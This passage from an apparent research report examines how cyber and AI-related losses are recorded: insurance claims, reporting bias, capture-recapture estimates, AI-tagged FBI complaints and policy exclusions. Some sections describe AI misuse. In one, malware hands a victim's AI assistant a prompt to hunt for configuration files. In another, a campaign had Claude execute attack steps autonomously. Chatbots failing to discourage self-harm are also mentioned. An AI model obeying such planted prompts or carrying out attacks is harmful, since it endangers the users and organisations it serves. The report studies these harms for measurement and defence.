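Some insurers refused to pay. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and insurers cited a clause excluding hostile or warlike acts. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck, most recently on appeal in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in early 2024. Mondelez sued Zurich over a claim of more than $100 million and settled in 2022. Lloyd's of London has since required its insurers' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks. The largest cyber loss on record was therefore partly a property claim and took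 years to resolve, and cyber policies might not cover it if it happened again.

NotPetya was extreme, but other large losses also spread through shared suppliers. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*, which covers the 50 largest incidents with multiple victim organisations, found a median cost of $90 million. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of the 50, and those 34 account for 99% of the losses, according to the Cyentia Institute's summary. In Verizon's data, attacks and failures in widely used software make up 2% of claims. One in forty of these claims exceeds $100 million, while one in forty of all claims exceeds $5 million. The $100 million figure is too low because the extreme cases were capped at the policy limit.

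Shared suppliers are a growing source of incidents. Pain and Romanosky report that intrusions through outside technology companies caused 23.3% of incidents in 2024, up from 10.9% in 2020. AI deployments also depend on shared suppliers, with more than 80% relying on three model providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems. A defect in one provider's model could therefore reach many companies at once.

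### Whether deception causes less correlated losses

Losses from social engineering are probably smaller and more independent than those from exploits, because an exploit works on every machine with the same flaw, while a false invoice has to persuade a particular clerk.

There is good evidence that losses from payment fraud are usually smaller than losses from ransomware. According to Verizon, a criminal who redirects an invoice can steal only what the invoice is worth, whereas ransomware gangs may base their demands on the victim's revenue. The median extortion loss in Verizon's claims data was more than double the median theft, and the gap was much wider among the largest losses. Business email compromise claims had a median of around $55,000, although a few reached $10 million. But fraud is among the most common and costliest types in the Cyentia Institute's collection of the 100 largest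 incidents, so payment fraud doesn't always have a light tail.

The evidence that losses are independent is weaker. Resilience attributes roughly 80% or more of its extortion losses to social engineering, and a criminal who deceives one employee at a shared supplier can reach all of the supplier's customers. The voice phishing campaigns of ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider show that a small group can use the same script against many companies. It is therefore reasonable to assume that losses from redirected invoices are independent, but not losses from deception that leads to a larger attack.

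Insurers could check their own records for waves of attacks, which would make the monthly number of claims vary more than chance predicts for independent claims. Edwards and colleagues found that the daily number of breaches varied too much for independent events at a constant rate. They suggest that different kinds of organisations have different rates, or that companies choose the same days to announce bad news. A similar analysis of fraud claims by date of theft would avoid the problem of shared announcement dates.

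### What a clean record proves

Rare, expensive events also raise the question of what to conclude when nothing has happened. If an event occurs at a steady average rate of *r* times a year, and each occurrence is independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−r × n). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

e^(−r × n) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

After ten years without an event, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is 0.3, or about one event every three years. If the event would cost $1 billion, that record is consistent with an expected loss of anywhere from almost nothing to $300 million a year.

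A single company's history is therefore weak evidence of how often uncommon attacks occur. Coalition's ransomware claims frequency was 0.32%, so a group of companies would need about 940 company-years without a claim to show that its rate was lower. If At-Bay's monitoring service had 50 customers in 2025, their year without an Akira claim would put the upper limit on their rate at 6%, nearly 20 times Coalition's frequency for all ransomware.

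Combining the records of many companies helps only if their losses are independent. If 1,000 companies go a year without an attack, the upper limit on each company's annual risk is 0.3% for attacks that strike companies separately. For an event like NotPetya, which strikes many companies at once, the same record is closer to one year of evidence than to 1,000. This also applies to a defect in an AI model that all 1,000 companies use.

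The rule also assumes a constant rate. A company that had no incidents from 2015 to 2024 can put its average rate for those years below 0.3 a year, but if malicious attacks are growing exponentially, as Eling and colleagues found, its rate in 2027 could be above that.

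## Reporting bias and why the datasets disagree

Breach investigators, insurers and the FBI each put a different threat first, and one insurer's claims have two different leaders.

| Records | What the ranking measures | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon's breach files | How attackers got in | Software exploits, 31% |
| Coalition's claims, by number | Kind of loss | Hijacked inboxes and transfer fraud, 58% |
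| Coalition's claims, by cost | Kind of loss, weighted by cost | Ransomware, 49% |
| FBI complaints, by money | Type of crime, weighted by reported loss | Investment fraud, 41% |

These rankings can all be accurate because the organisations behind them differ in whose losses they include, what they count, how they label each case and which costs they add up.

### Why each ranking has a different leader

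Only the FBI's records show investment fraud in first place, because its victims are mostly private individuals, whom Verizon and Coalition largely leave out. Without the four large crime types that mainly affect individuals (investment fraud, fake support, romance fraud and government impersonation), business email compromise leads the FBI's list at $3.0 billion, and the ranking is much closer to what insurers see.

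Verizon ranks the ways attackers get in, while Coalition ranks kinds of loss. An attack that exploits a flaw and then runs ransomware counts toward both Verizon's 31% and Coalition's 49%, so the two figures don't conflict. Stolen credentials are more common than exploits if the count covers every technique used in a breach instead of only the first. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2025), which draws on public records, found that attackers compromised user credentials in 43% to 60% of incidents over the past decade, compared with 39% of Verizon's breaches.

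How insurers label claims also affects their figures. Coalition's 58% combines hijacked inboxes (31%) and transfer fraud (27%), but Coalition found no confirmed email compromise in 39% of the transfer frauds. Removing those would lower the 58% to about 47%, still more than double ransomware's 21%. In NetDiligence's pool of 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, however, ransomware caused more claims than business email compromise (26% versus 19%).

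Ransomware ranks first by cost among Coalition's claims partly because Coalition recovers some stolen payments. If Coalition's averages exclude the recovered money, then without those recoveries hijacked inboxes and transfer fraud would together have cost about $991 per policy, more than ransomware's $870.

Insurers' rules also affect which losses are included in an average. Verizon's study of insurance costs started with 69,683 claims and reasonably excluded the 31,502 on which insurers had paid nothing and set nothing aside, because such a claim shows only that the loss was below the deductible. The study's $83,000 median therefore describes claims on which insurers had paid or set aside money. Only about 27% of all the claims are known to have cost more than $83,000.

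Whichever rules apply, rankings by number of cases differ from rankings by cost in both the FBI's complaints and Coalition's claims, and individuals face a different mix of threats than companies do. A consumer protection agency that used insurers' rankings would miss the fake trading platforms that account for most of the money its public loses, and a manufacturer that used the FBI's rankings would spend too little on ransomware.

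Claim frequency and cost per policy can also move in opposite directions. Insurance Times' *The data suggests a turning point in the economics of ransomware* (2026) reports that Coalition's claims per policy rose 3% in 2025 while the average loss fell 19%, so the cost per policy fell by about 17%.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Unrecorded harms are harder to correct for than differences in labels. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a public AI incident database as a funnel with six filters. Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm gets a call in the owner's cloned voice and pays a fake supplier.

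| Filter | What must happen | How the case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | The payment looks routine and nobody checks it |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises that AI played a part | The firm assumes a human mimic made the call |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | Nobody recorded the call |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The owner is embarrassed and tells only the bank |
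| Capture | The database's collectors find the report | Only a local paper covers the case |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The database excludes fraud |

Crime complaints and insurance claims pass through similar filters, although a victim doesn't need to recognise AI to report a theft.

The number of records is the true number of harms multiplied by the pass rate of each filter, where each rate applies only to the cases that got through the earlier filters:

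records = harms × detection × attribution × recording × disclosure × capture × scope

If each of the six filters passes 80% of cases, the database keeps 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If attribution passes 10% and the others still pass 80%, it keeps about 3%. Doubling the attribution rate to 20% would double the number of records, while raising any other filter to 100% would add only 25%. A regulator that wants better data on voice fraud might therefore gain more from helping banks recognise cloned voices than from building a larger database.

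Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, define *reporting propensity* as the number of breaches reported in a period divided by the number that occurred. This proportion can be very low. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, and that these are a biased sample by company revenue, industry and type of incident.

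Surveys can directly measure how many fraud victims report what happened. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024) found that 37% of scam victims, averaged across 12 countries, told nobody. Of those who told someone, 27% told the authorities, so about 17% of all victims did. In South Korea, 54% of victims told nobody, but 57% of the others went to the authorities, or 26% of all victims. Official records can therefore be more complete than average even in a country where more victims than average tell nobody.

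Mengesha and colleagues use a much lower reporting rate from American surveys between 2005 and 2017, in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. They multiply the number of complaints the FBI received about cryptocurrency investment fraud by about 20 and get roughly 1.24 million victims in 2025. A reporting rate of 17% would give about 365,000. Like DSIT's rate, neither rate is reliable for scaling up large losses, because both cover many small frauds.

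#### How reporting can reverse a ranking

Suppose that in one year criminals use cloned voices to defraud 1,000 pensioners, and faulty AI systems expose customer data at 200 companies. If 2% of the pensioners' cases and 30% of the companies' cases reach a database, the database will contain 20 voice frauds and 60 data exposures. Voice fraud will appear to be a third as common as data exposure, although it was five times as common.

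Such reversals are most likely when harm to one group of victims is much more likely to be reported than harm to another. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include an American chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media, but to miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of company disclosures, notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

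A harm with three times as many records as another is more common only if its reporting rate is less than three times as high. In the example, the reporting rates differ by a factor of 15, so the ranking by record count is wrong.

The FBI's totals for investment fraud and business email compromise pass this test. Investment fraud losses are 2.9 times as large, so the order would be wrong only if victims of investment fraud reported their losses at least 2.9 times as fully as victims of email fraud. Victims of email fraud are more likely to be the ones who report more fully, since companies report quickly in the hope of getting their money back and many investment victims don't yet know about the fraud, so the true gap is probably wider than the recorded one.

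### Dividing by exposure

An incident count can rise because an activity has become more dangerous or because there is more of it. Dividing by exposure, such as miles driven, separates the two. Since 2021, American companies that operate self-driving vehicles have had to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, an increase of 90%. They estimate that miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles.

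The mileage is less certain than the crash count. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from milestones that Waymo had announced, and assumed that the company drove about 59% of all self-driving miles, the average of two estimates (49% and 68%). If the share were 68%, the total would be about 137 million miles, with 7.5 crashes per million. The crash rate would still have fallen, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact share.

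Their study of chatbots and self-harm has a more serious weakness. They estimate that Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also estimate that the chatbots encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a fall from 60% to 33%. But Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying each year's total by failure rates that they derived from OpenAI's tests of its own models, so the whole fall comes from those rates. If other companies' chatbots improved less, or if the tests were easier than real conversations, the actual fall could be much smaller.

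Dividing by exposure is hardest for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't publish their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that public data couldn't show whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were becoming more successful. The breaches Verizon recorded at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while its total for the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's records didn't give the victim's size, so the fall could easily be noise. No source gave the number of attempted attacks.

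### Comparing counts before and after a reporting law

A new reporting law can show how much companies were leaving out, because it changes what they must disclose from a known date. When Australia made notification of serious data breaches compulsory in 2018, notifications rose 712%, to about eight times the previous number. If the number of breaches stayed the same, companies had been reporting at most about 12% of them, and less if some ignored the new law. The share would be higher if breaches were increasing or if the publicity led companies to notify minor cases out of caution.

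Reporting laws that take effect at different times can create a false trend in incident data. American states adopted breach notification laws between 2002 and 2018, and national cyber incident databases include reports made under those laws. Avanzi and colleagues argue that the staggered laws, growing media attention and the addition of new sources could make the databases grow even if the risk stayed the same. These factors could have contributed to the exponential growth in malicious incidents that Eling and colleagues found over two decades.

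Avanzi and colleagues avoided this problem by using reports that companies had sent to the attorneys general of eight states under rules that had changed little. They also estimated how many breaches companies had suffered but not yet reported, because reporting delays were getting longer and the counts for recent months would otherwise be too low. The number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards in all eight states. This is better evidence of a real increase than the size of a national database, but it covers only breaches of personal information. We can learn little from it about payment fraud, or about ransomware attacks in which nobody steals personal data.

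Mandatory reporting doesn't guarantee a complete record either. Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report incidents that significantly disrupt them. Ali and Hicks sent 22 freedom of information requests to the authorities that receive these reports and found 30 cybersecurity reports for 2024. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted 89 "highly significant" or "significant" incidents in the year to August 2024. Ali and Hicks infer that the regulations may miss around two-thirds of such incidents.

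That is a rough estimate, because the Centre also counts incidents at organisations that the regulations don't cover. On the other hand, the 30 reports covered at most 26 separate incidents, because five came from Scottish health bodies affected by a single breach at a supplier, SMS-Teknik. The reports also contained little information about causes. England's health department knew that five of its six reportable incidents were ransomware, but it had no data on how the attackers had got in. A law of this kind would help a government count serious attacks on hospitals, but it wouldn't help it choose between patching and staff training.

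### Checking reports against criminals' records

Criminals know who their victims are, even when the victims don't report the crime. In 2022, FBI agents got into the systems of a ransomware gang called Hive and stayed there for seven months. According to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), the FBI's director estimated that only about 20% of Hive's victims reported a problem to law enforcement in that time.

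Underreporting changes the comparison between ransomware and business email compromise. The FBI's ransomware complaints come to about $970 million at Coalition's average loss. If they represent a fifth of all attacks, the true total is about $4.9 billion, more than the $3.0 billion recorded for business email compromise. Business email compromise would still rank higher if less than about 60% of its losses were reported to the FBI, and nobody has measured that rate. Investment fraud, at $8.6 billion before any correction, would stay ahead of ransomware.

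Police rarely get inside a gang's systems, but many gangs run leak sites, where they publish the names or data of victims who refuse to pay. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) compares Dutch victims on these sites from 2019 to 2022 with police files. Police knew of 30 of the 63 victims (48%), including 24 of the 40 with more than 50 employees but only 6 of the 23 smaller ones. A ranking of victims based on police files would therefore overstate larger companies' share of ransomware attacks.

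The 48% is probably too high for ransomware in general. Companies that pay quietly usually don't appear on a leak site, and may also be less likely to call the police. Gangs don't name every victim who refuses to pay, and they may prefer to name well-known companies because that improves the gang's reputation. Most AI harms have no comparable record. When a faulty medical chatbot misleads people, for example, there is no criminal group keeping a list of them.

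### Estimating unseen cases from overlapping lists

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases none of them recorded. Biologists developed it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch had marks.

Suppose that a police list has 200 attacks, an incident response firm's list has 150, and 30 attacks are on both. The police have 30 of the firm's 150 cases, or 20%. If the firm's cases are typical, the police have 20% of all attacks, so there were about 1,000:

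total = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 320 different attacks, which leaves about 680 that neither has.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers break this assumption. If shared sources doubled the overlap to 60, the estimate would fall to 500, even though the true number was still 1,000. Mengesha and colleagues think the two best-known public databases of AI incidents probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, so an estimate based on their overlap would be too low. It would also miss harms that journalists never cover, because those can't appear on either list.

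The estimate can also be too high because the overlap between the lists is too small. This happens if victims who hire specialists tend not to call the police, or if analysts fail to notice that two entries describe the same attack, for instance because one list uses a parent company's name and the other a subsidiary's.

Meurs and colleagues used three lists of Dutch ransomware attacks (police reports, the files of a large incident response firm, and leak sites), which let them estimate some of the links between the lists. After matching the lists, they had 477 different attacks.

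| Size of company | Attacks on at least one list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| More than 250 employees | 57 | 138 |
| 51 to 250 employees | 88 | 219 |
| Up to 50 employees | 332 | about 2,700 |

They consider the first two estimates reliable and the third unreliable. For small companies, the number of unseen attacks could be between about 1,300 and 7,100. They write in their abstract that police received reports of 41% of attacks on large companies, but 41% is the share that appears on at least one of the three lists. The police files alone contain 48 of the estimated 138 attacks, or 35%.

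Even the estimates for large companies depend on the choice of model. When Meurs and colleagues allowed for a link between reporting to the police and appearing on a leak site, the estimated number of unseen attacks rose from 81 to 169 for large companies and from about 2,400 to 12,000 for small ones. The model with this link fit slightly better on one standard measure and slightly worse on another, and they chose the model without it. When they left out small companies, for which the police and leak-site lists barely overlap, the estimate for large companies was again 81, which supports their choice.

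As an outside check, an official Dutch survey puts the yearly risk of a ransomware attack at 3.2% for large companies and 1.9% for medium-sized ones, compared with 1.3% and 0.6% from the three lists. Meurs and colleagues regard the results as close, but the survey's figures are about two and a half to three times as high, perhaps because companies also reported failed attacks and attacks on their suppliers. Both methods show a higher risk for large companies than for medium-sized ones, which may be enough for deciding whom to protect first.

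### When a steady harm appears to grow

Suppose an AI tool harms 1,000 people every year. In the first year, 2% of cases reach a database, and in the third year, after a widely reported lawsuit, 6% do. The number of new records rises from 20 a year to 60, although the number of people harmed hasn't changed.

Trout and colleagues faced this problem when they built an index of AI incidents to compare with the growth in AI use. Public attention to AI leads to more reports, so incidents can seem to increase with use even if they don't. As AI becomes routine, journalists may lose interest in individual cases, which lowers the count. Trout and colleagues suspect that this growing under-reporting has the larger effect.

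Better detection, like more attention, can raise the number of recorded incidents. An AI company that spends more on finding misuse will find more of it. There is plenty left to find, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Better monitors could add incidents that previously went unnoticed.

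Something similar may have happened with hijacked inboxes. According to Help Net Security, Coalition's claims for them became 15% more frequent in 2025 while the average loss fell 28%, a drop it attributes to faster detection and response. Claims may have risen because attackers hijacked more inboxes, but companies that notice intrusions sooner will also notice some they would once have missed, and those are likely to be cheap. Either way, the cost per policy fell by about 17%.

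Changes in how staff grade the severity of incidents can also produce a trend. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled 430 incidents in one year and 429 in the next, but the number it considered nationally significant rose from 89 to 204. Ali and Hicks take the increase as a sign that the reporting law misses even more than they estimated. Attacks may well have become more damaging, but the number would also rise if staff had started grading similar incidents as more serious.

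Mengesha and colleagues point out that a constant bias cancels out when analysts compare two periods. If 2% of cases reach the database in both years, twice as many records means twice as many cases. The trend can therefore be right even when the totals are far too low, provided that none of the six filters has changed.

The size of recorded cases can help show whether a filter changed. Large breaches are hard to hide, so better reporting should mostly add small ones. In the eight American states that Avanzi and colleagues studied, breaches of all sizes became more frequent after 2020, which suggests at least part of the rise was real.

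## AI in recorded attacks, fraud and insurance claims

The FBI's complaint center, IC3, began tagging complaints that mention AI in 2025, so there is no 2024 figure for comparison. Its staff tagged 22,364 complaints with total losses of $893 million, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. PPC Land, a news site on online advertising, gives the tagged losses for several types of crime.

| Crime type | Losses tagged as AI | All reported losses | Share tagged |
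|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

The gap between 7% and 1% probably reflects what victims notice more than what criminals use. The FBI describes fake investment clubs that show victims AI-generated videos of celebrities and executives. An investor who learns that the celebrity never endorsed the club knows the video was fake, but a clerk who paid a false invoice has only an email, which looks the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

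The FBI takes the difference between $632 million and $8.6 billion as evidence that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the difference would be just as large if AI had played no part in the other cases. The $893 million isn't a safe minimum either, because a fake trading platform can advertise an "AI trading robot" that doesn't exist, and a victim who describes the offer will mention AI even if the criminals used none.

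Investment frauds tagged as involving AI cost victims $145,000 on average, compared with $117,000 for other investment frauds. AI may make these frauds more convincing, but victims who lost more may also write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

For some crimes, the money lost isn't a good measure of the harm. Victims reported almost $13 million in losses from job scams involving AI, in which applicants use altered voices or deepfake video (realistic fake footage of a person) in online interviews. According to PPC Land, the FBI says the figure is modest because the criminals are trying to get into company networks. If they later steal data, the loss will probably be recorded under another crime type.

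### Who can see the AI

Whether a case gets an AI label depends on who records it, because different uses of AI leave evidence in different places.

| Use of AI | Who could recognise it | What that person or company usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes a phishing email | The AI company, if it detects the request | Whether anyone fell for the email |
| A criminal clones an executive's voice | The victim, once the fraud comes to light | Which tool the criminal used |
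| Malware sends instructions to an AI tool on the victim's computer | The investigator | AI that the attacker used before the break-in |
| A company's own chatbot gives bad advice | The company, if it keeps records of the answers | Whether the customer acted on the advice |

Google Cloud describes a case of the third kind. Attackers tampered with code in NPM, a public code library for software developers, so that it installed a program that steals login details. The program checked whether the developer's computer had an AI assistant and, if so, gave it a ready-made prompt to search for configuration files. Investigators could tell that AI was used because the prompt was in the malware. If the attackers had instead used a chatbot to write the malware, investigators would probably have found no evidence of it.

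Google Cloud doesn't consider 2025 to be the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI", and says that most successful intrusions still come from human and systemic failures. It also reports that attackers increasingly used AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware. Both can be true, because an attack that AI made faster or cheaper can still succeed through an unpatched server. The first finding therefore doesn't establish how much AI helped attackers.

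Headlines can describe attacks as AI-assisted when the evidence doesn't support it. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, applied Verizon's 31% figure to AI-assisted attacks in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). That figure is the share of breaches that began with any software exploit, whether or not the attacker used AI.

### What attackers ask AI to do

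An AI company can see what attackers ask its model to do, which victims can't. Verizon worked with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to study 793 attackers whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026 for breaking its usage rules. They sorted the attackers' requests using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques from the American non-profit MITRE. The median attacker sought help with 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50.

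Phishing made up 44% of the requests about getting into a system, and exploits made up 32%. The share of breaches that began with phishing stayed flat in Verizon's data, and the share that began with email phishing fell in Google Cloud's. These shares would probably have grown if AI had made phishing much more successful against organisations. Verizon suggests that AI may help inexperienced criminals write good English without making their messages more successful than those already in circulation.

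Verizon also tested whether AI was leading attackers to unusual methods. For each technique an attacker asked about, it counted the known hacking tools and malware that use it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that attackers were mainly using AI to automate techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

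That test can miss how autonomous an attack is, as *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's longer analysis, points out. The analysis covers 832 banned accounts, including one belonging to the group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. That group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated a medium risk. Its attack differed because Claude carried out the steps one after another and decided what to do next. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so a count of rare techniques would make the most autonomous attack in the collection look ordinary.

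Guru and colleagues scored each account on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed and the possible impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The sample includes only accounts from one company's customers that had enough detail to analyse, and the score doesn't measure whether an attack succeeded. The rise is therefore good evidence that some attackers were using AI for more dangerous work, but it can't be used to estimate the number of victims or the financial losses.

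Attackers still used AI mostly to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 69% sought help developing malware or other tools, while only 6.5% used AI to move between computers inside a victim's network. The account data end in March 2026. Verizon wrote much of its analysis in February 2026, shortly before AI models became much better at finding software flaws, and warned that its assessment might be out of date by publication.

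### More hijacked inboxes

Insurance claims are the clearest sign so far that losses are changing. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) reports that claims for hijacked inboxes at Coalition became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and that their frequency kept rising into 2026. The frequency of all cyber claims had stayed fairly stable from 2022 through 2025.

Woods sees growing evidence that AI-enabled automation is contributing to the increase, but he doesn't say how much it contributes. Criminals used to have to write phishing messages, steal passwords, log in and search inboxes for something valuable themselves. He argues that AI can increasingly do all of this, which makes companies that were once too small to bother with worth attacking. His example is EvilTokens, an AI-enabled phishing service for criminals. It emerged in February 2026, so it can't have started the rise, though it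 may have helped sustain it.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 30% increase. Before the rise, 100,000 policies would have produced about 205 of these claims in half a year. Random variation would typically move that number by about 14, while a 30% increase adds about 60. But this calculation assumes that the claims are independent, and a single criminal group using the same method on many companies could also cause a jump of that size.

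#### Deepfakes in claims and surveys

Coalition also handled a deepfake claim in 2026. An employee joined a video call with what seemed to be the parent company's chief executive, who described a confidential acquisition in Asia. The employee was sent to a fake outside law firm, signed a non-disclosure agreement, checked the payment instructions with the firm's supposed lawyer and transferred $190,000 to Hong Kong.

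The loss was only about a third larger than Coalition's average loss from transfer fraud, despite the sophisticated method. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million, over 100 times as much, after a deepfake video call with an employee in Hong Kong. Two cases are too few to establish a typical loss, but they suggest that losses from deepfake fraud may have a heavy tail, as other cyber losses do.

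*Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 297 heads of cybersecurity by the research firm Gartner between March and May 2026. In the previous year, 41% had at least one incident involving a deepfake on an audio call, and 36% had one on a video call. Email attacks affected 79%, and fraudulent calls or text messages affected 58%.

Gartner counted attempts as well as successful frauds, so the 41% is the share of companies that encountered deepfakes, not the share that lost money. The figures also understate the gap between deepfakes and email, because a company with one deepfake call and 500 phishing emails counts once in each group. Respondents could report only the fakes that somebody recognised, and they may have mistaken some real or merely edited voices for fakes. The survey is a reason to check how staff confirm payment requests, but it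 doesn't show whether deepfakes or email cause larger losses.

### AI in liability claims

AI ranks much higher among companies' worries than among their insurance claims. In the yearly survey of business risks by the insurer Allianz Commercial (2026), 32% of respondents named AI, which put it second behind cyber incidents (42%), up from tenth the year before. Yet AI is not among the top 20 causes of insurance claims, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026).

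A worry can be reasonable before there are losses, since a claim may come years after the event. Allianz's *AI Risk* (July 2026) gives a second explanation, a large "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a role but nobody can prove it. Allianz's November report divides AI losses into four types, which Hinton summarises.

| Type of loss | AI's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | An AI system causes harm through a mistake, decision or output | A crash victim said that a truck's driver-assistance system had missed a vehicle in its blind spot |
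| AI-related | AI is a major factor in a legal, governance or supplier problem | Investors sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do ("AI washing") |
| AI-accelerated | AI increases the scale of a harmful activity | Deepfake fraud or automated cyberattacks |
| AI-dependency | Reliance on AI makes another loss worse | A retailer's warehouses had to work on paper during an outage |

A retailer ran AI forecasting, stock control and warehouse operations on a supply chain platform, which failed after a cyber-related outage. Staff then picked the wrong products and deliveries ran late. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims center, says dependence on AI contributed more to such losses than the outage itself. His claim depends on what would have happened without AI, and a warehouse that relied on ordinary software might have struggled almost as much.

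Insurers classify claims by the policy that pays, and these four types fall under different policies. The truck crash becomes a motor or product liability claim. AI washing falls under directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers company leaders sued over their decisions. Deepfake fraud goes to a cyber or crime policy, and the retailer's losses go to business interruption. These labels are accurate, but none refers to AI. Chubb similarly describes AI in its *Risk Management* pages as a multiplier of existing kinds of loss, not a source of entirely new ones.

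Allianz is building a system to record the cause of each loss in every type of insurance it sells. The causes will still be hard to label. If a facial recognition tool breaks privacy law, for example, the insurer could record an AI claim, a privacy claim or both. A company may also not know that AI contributed to a loss if its staff used public AI tools without approval.

The insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM warn that a company that keeps no record of its AI's prompts, responses and actions may be unable to reconstruct what happened in an incident (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*). Ordinary computer logs may record that a payment left the account, but not why an AI agent made it.

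#### Lawsuits that name AI

AI cases are easiest to count when the dispute is about AI. Allianz, citing Cornerstone Research, reports seven AI-related securities class actions (lawsuits on behalf of a company's investors) in the United States in 2023 and 16 in 2025. The D&O Diary, a trade blog, counted 22 in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of about 33 a year. The two sources may define such cases differently, so the apparent rise in 2026 is uncertain. By mid-2026, artists and media companies had also filed 115 intellectual property lawsuits against AI developers.

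These counts don't depend on anyone detecting hidden AI, because an investor who sues over AI washing has to mention AI. But they don't show whether AI led to more lawsuits. Lawyers often sue after a company's share price falls, and they may now cite its statements about AI where they would once have cited its sales forecasts.

Allianz estimates that a case like the truck crash or a large AI washing lawsuit could cost the insurance industry about $100 million. Losses of that size can move a category from almost nothing to one of the most expensive in a single year, so a category's place outside the top 20 is weak evidence that its risk is small. Insurers have had to rely on opinion so far. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed its members about possible AI losses because there were no claims data.

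### Silent coverage and exclusions

Many policies were written before companies used AI widely, and they neither name AI losses nor exclude them. The insurer may then have to pay for a risk it never priced, which is known as *silent coverage*. Merck's claim under its property policies for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack was an earlier example. Hinton reports that RAND found most insurers still silent on AI in 2026.

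Insurers can remove the uncertainty by stating in their policies whether they cover AI-related losses. Beazley has confirmed that its cyber policies cover AI-driven attacks, as do its policies for technology companies whose services fail. Other insurers have added exclusions, which are spreading faster outside cyber insurance than within it. That makes sense because cyber insurers already know how to price the losses from a phishing email, even one written by AI, while an AI system that gives thousands of customers bad advice is a new risk for liability insurers.

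The wording of a policy also determines what appears in the loss record. Suppose an accountant's AI tool miscalculates a client's tax and the client loses $300,000. If the accountant's policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer would probably record a professional liability claim. If the policy explicitly covers AI, the insurer has a reason to record an AI claim. If it excludes AI, the insurer refuses to pay or the accountant never files a claim, and the loss may not be recorded at all. As more policies exclude AI, recorded AI losses could fall even while actual losses rise.

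Policy terms for fraud have a similar effect. *AI sharpens attacks on law firms* (Snape, 2026) reports that specialists at the underwriter Amwins see small sublimits, uncertain coverage and verification requirements as the main issues for law firms facing AI-aided attacks. A sublimit is a lower cap on one kind of loss within a policy. With a hypothetical sublimit of $100,000, an insurer would record a $190,000 deepfake fraud as a $100,000 loss.

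Who sent the money, where it went and how the company checked the request can all affect a claim, a specialist at the insurance broker HUB explains in *Wire fraud exposes the gaps between cyber and crime coverage* (Snape, 2026). The employee in Coalition's deepfake case checked the payment instructions, but with a lawyer whom the criminals had supplied. A policy that requires a call to a number already on file might not cover such a loss. That condition would apply whether the voice was real or cloned, so the insurer would have little reason to find out which it was.

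### Measuring the excess instead of the label

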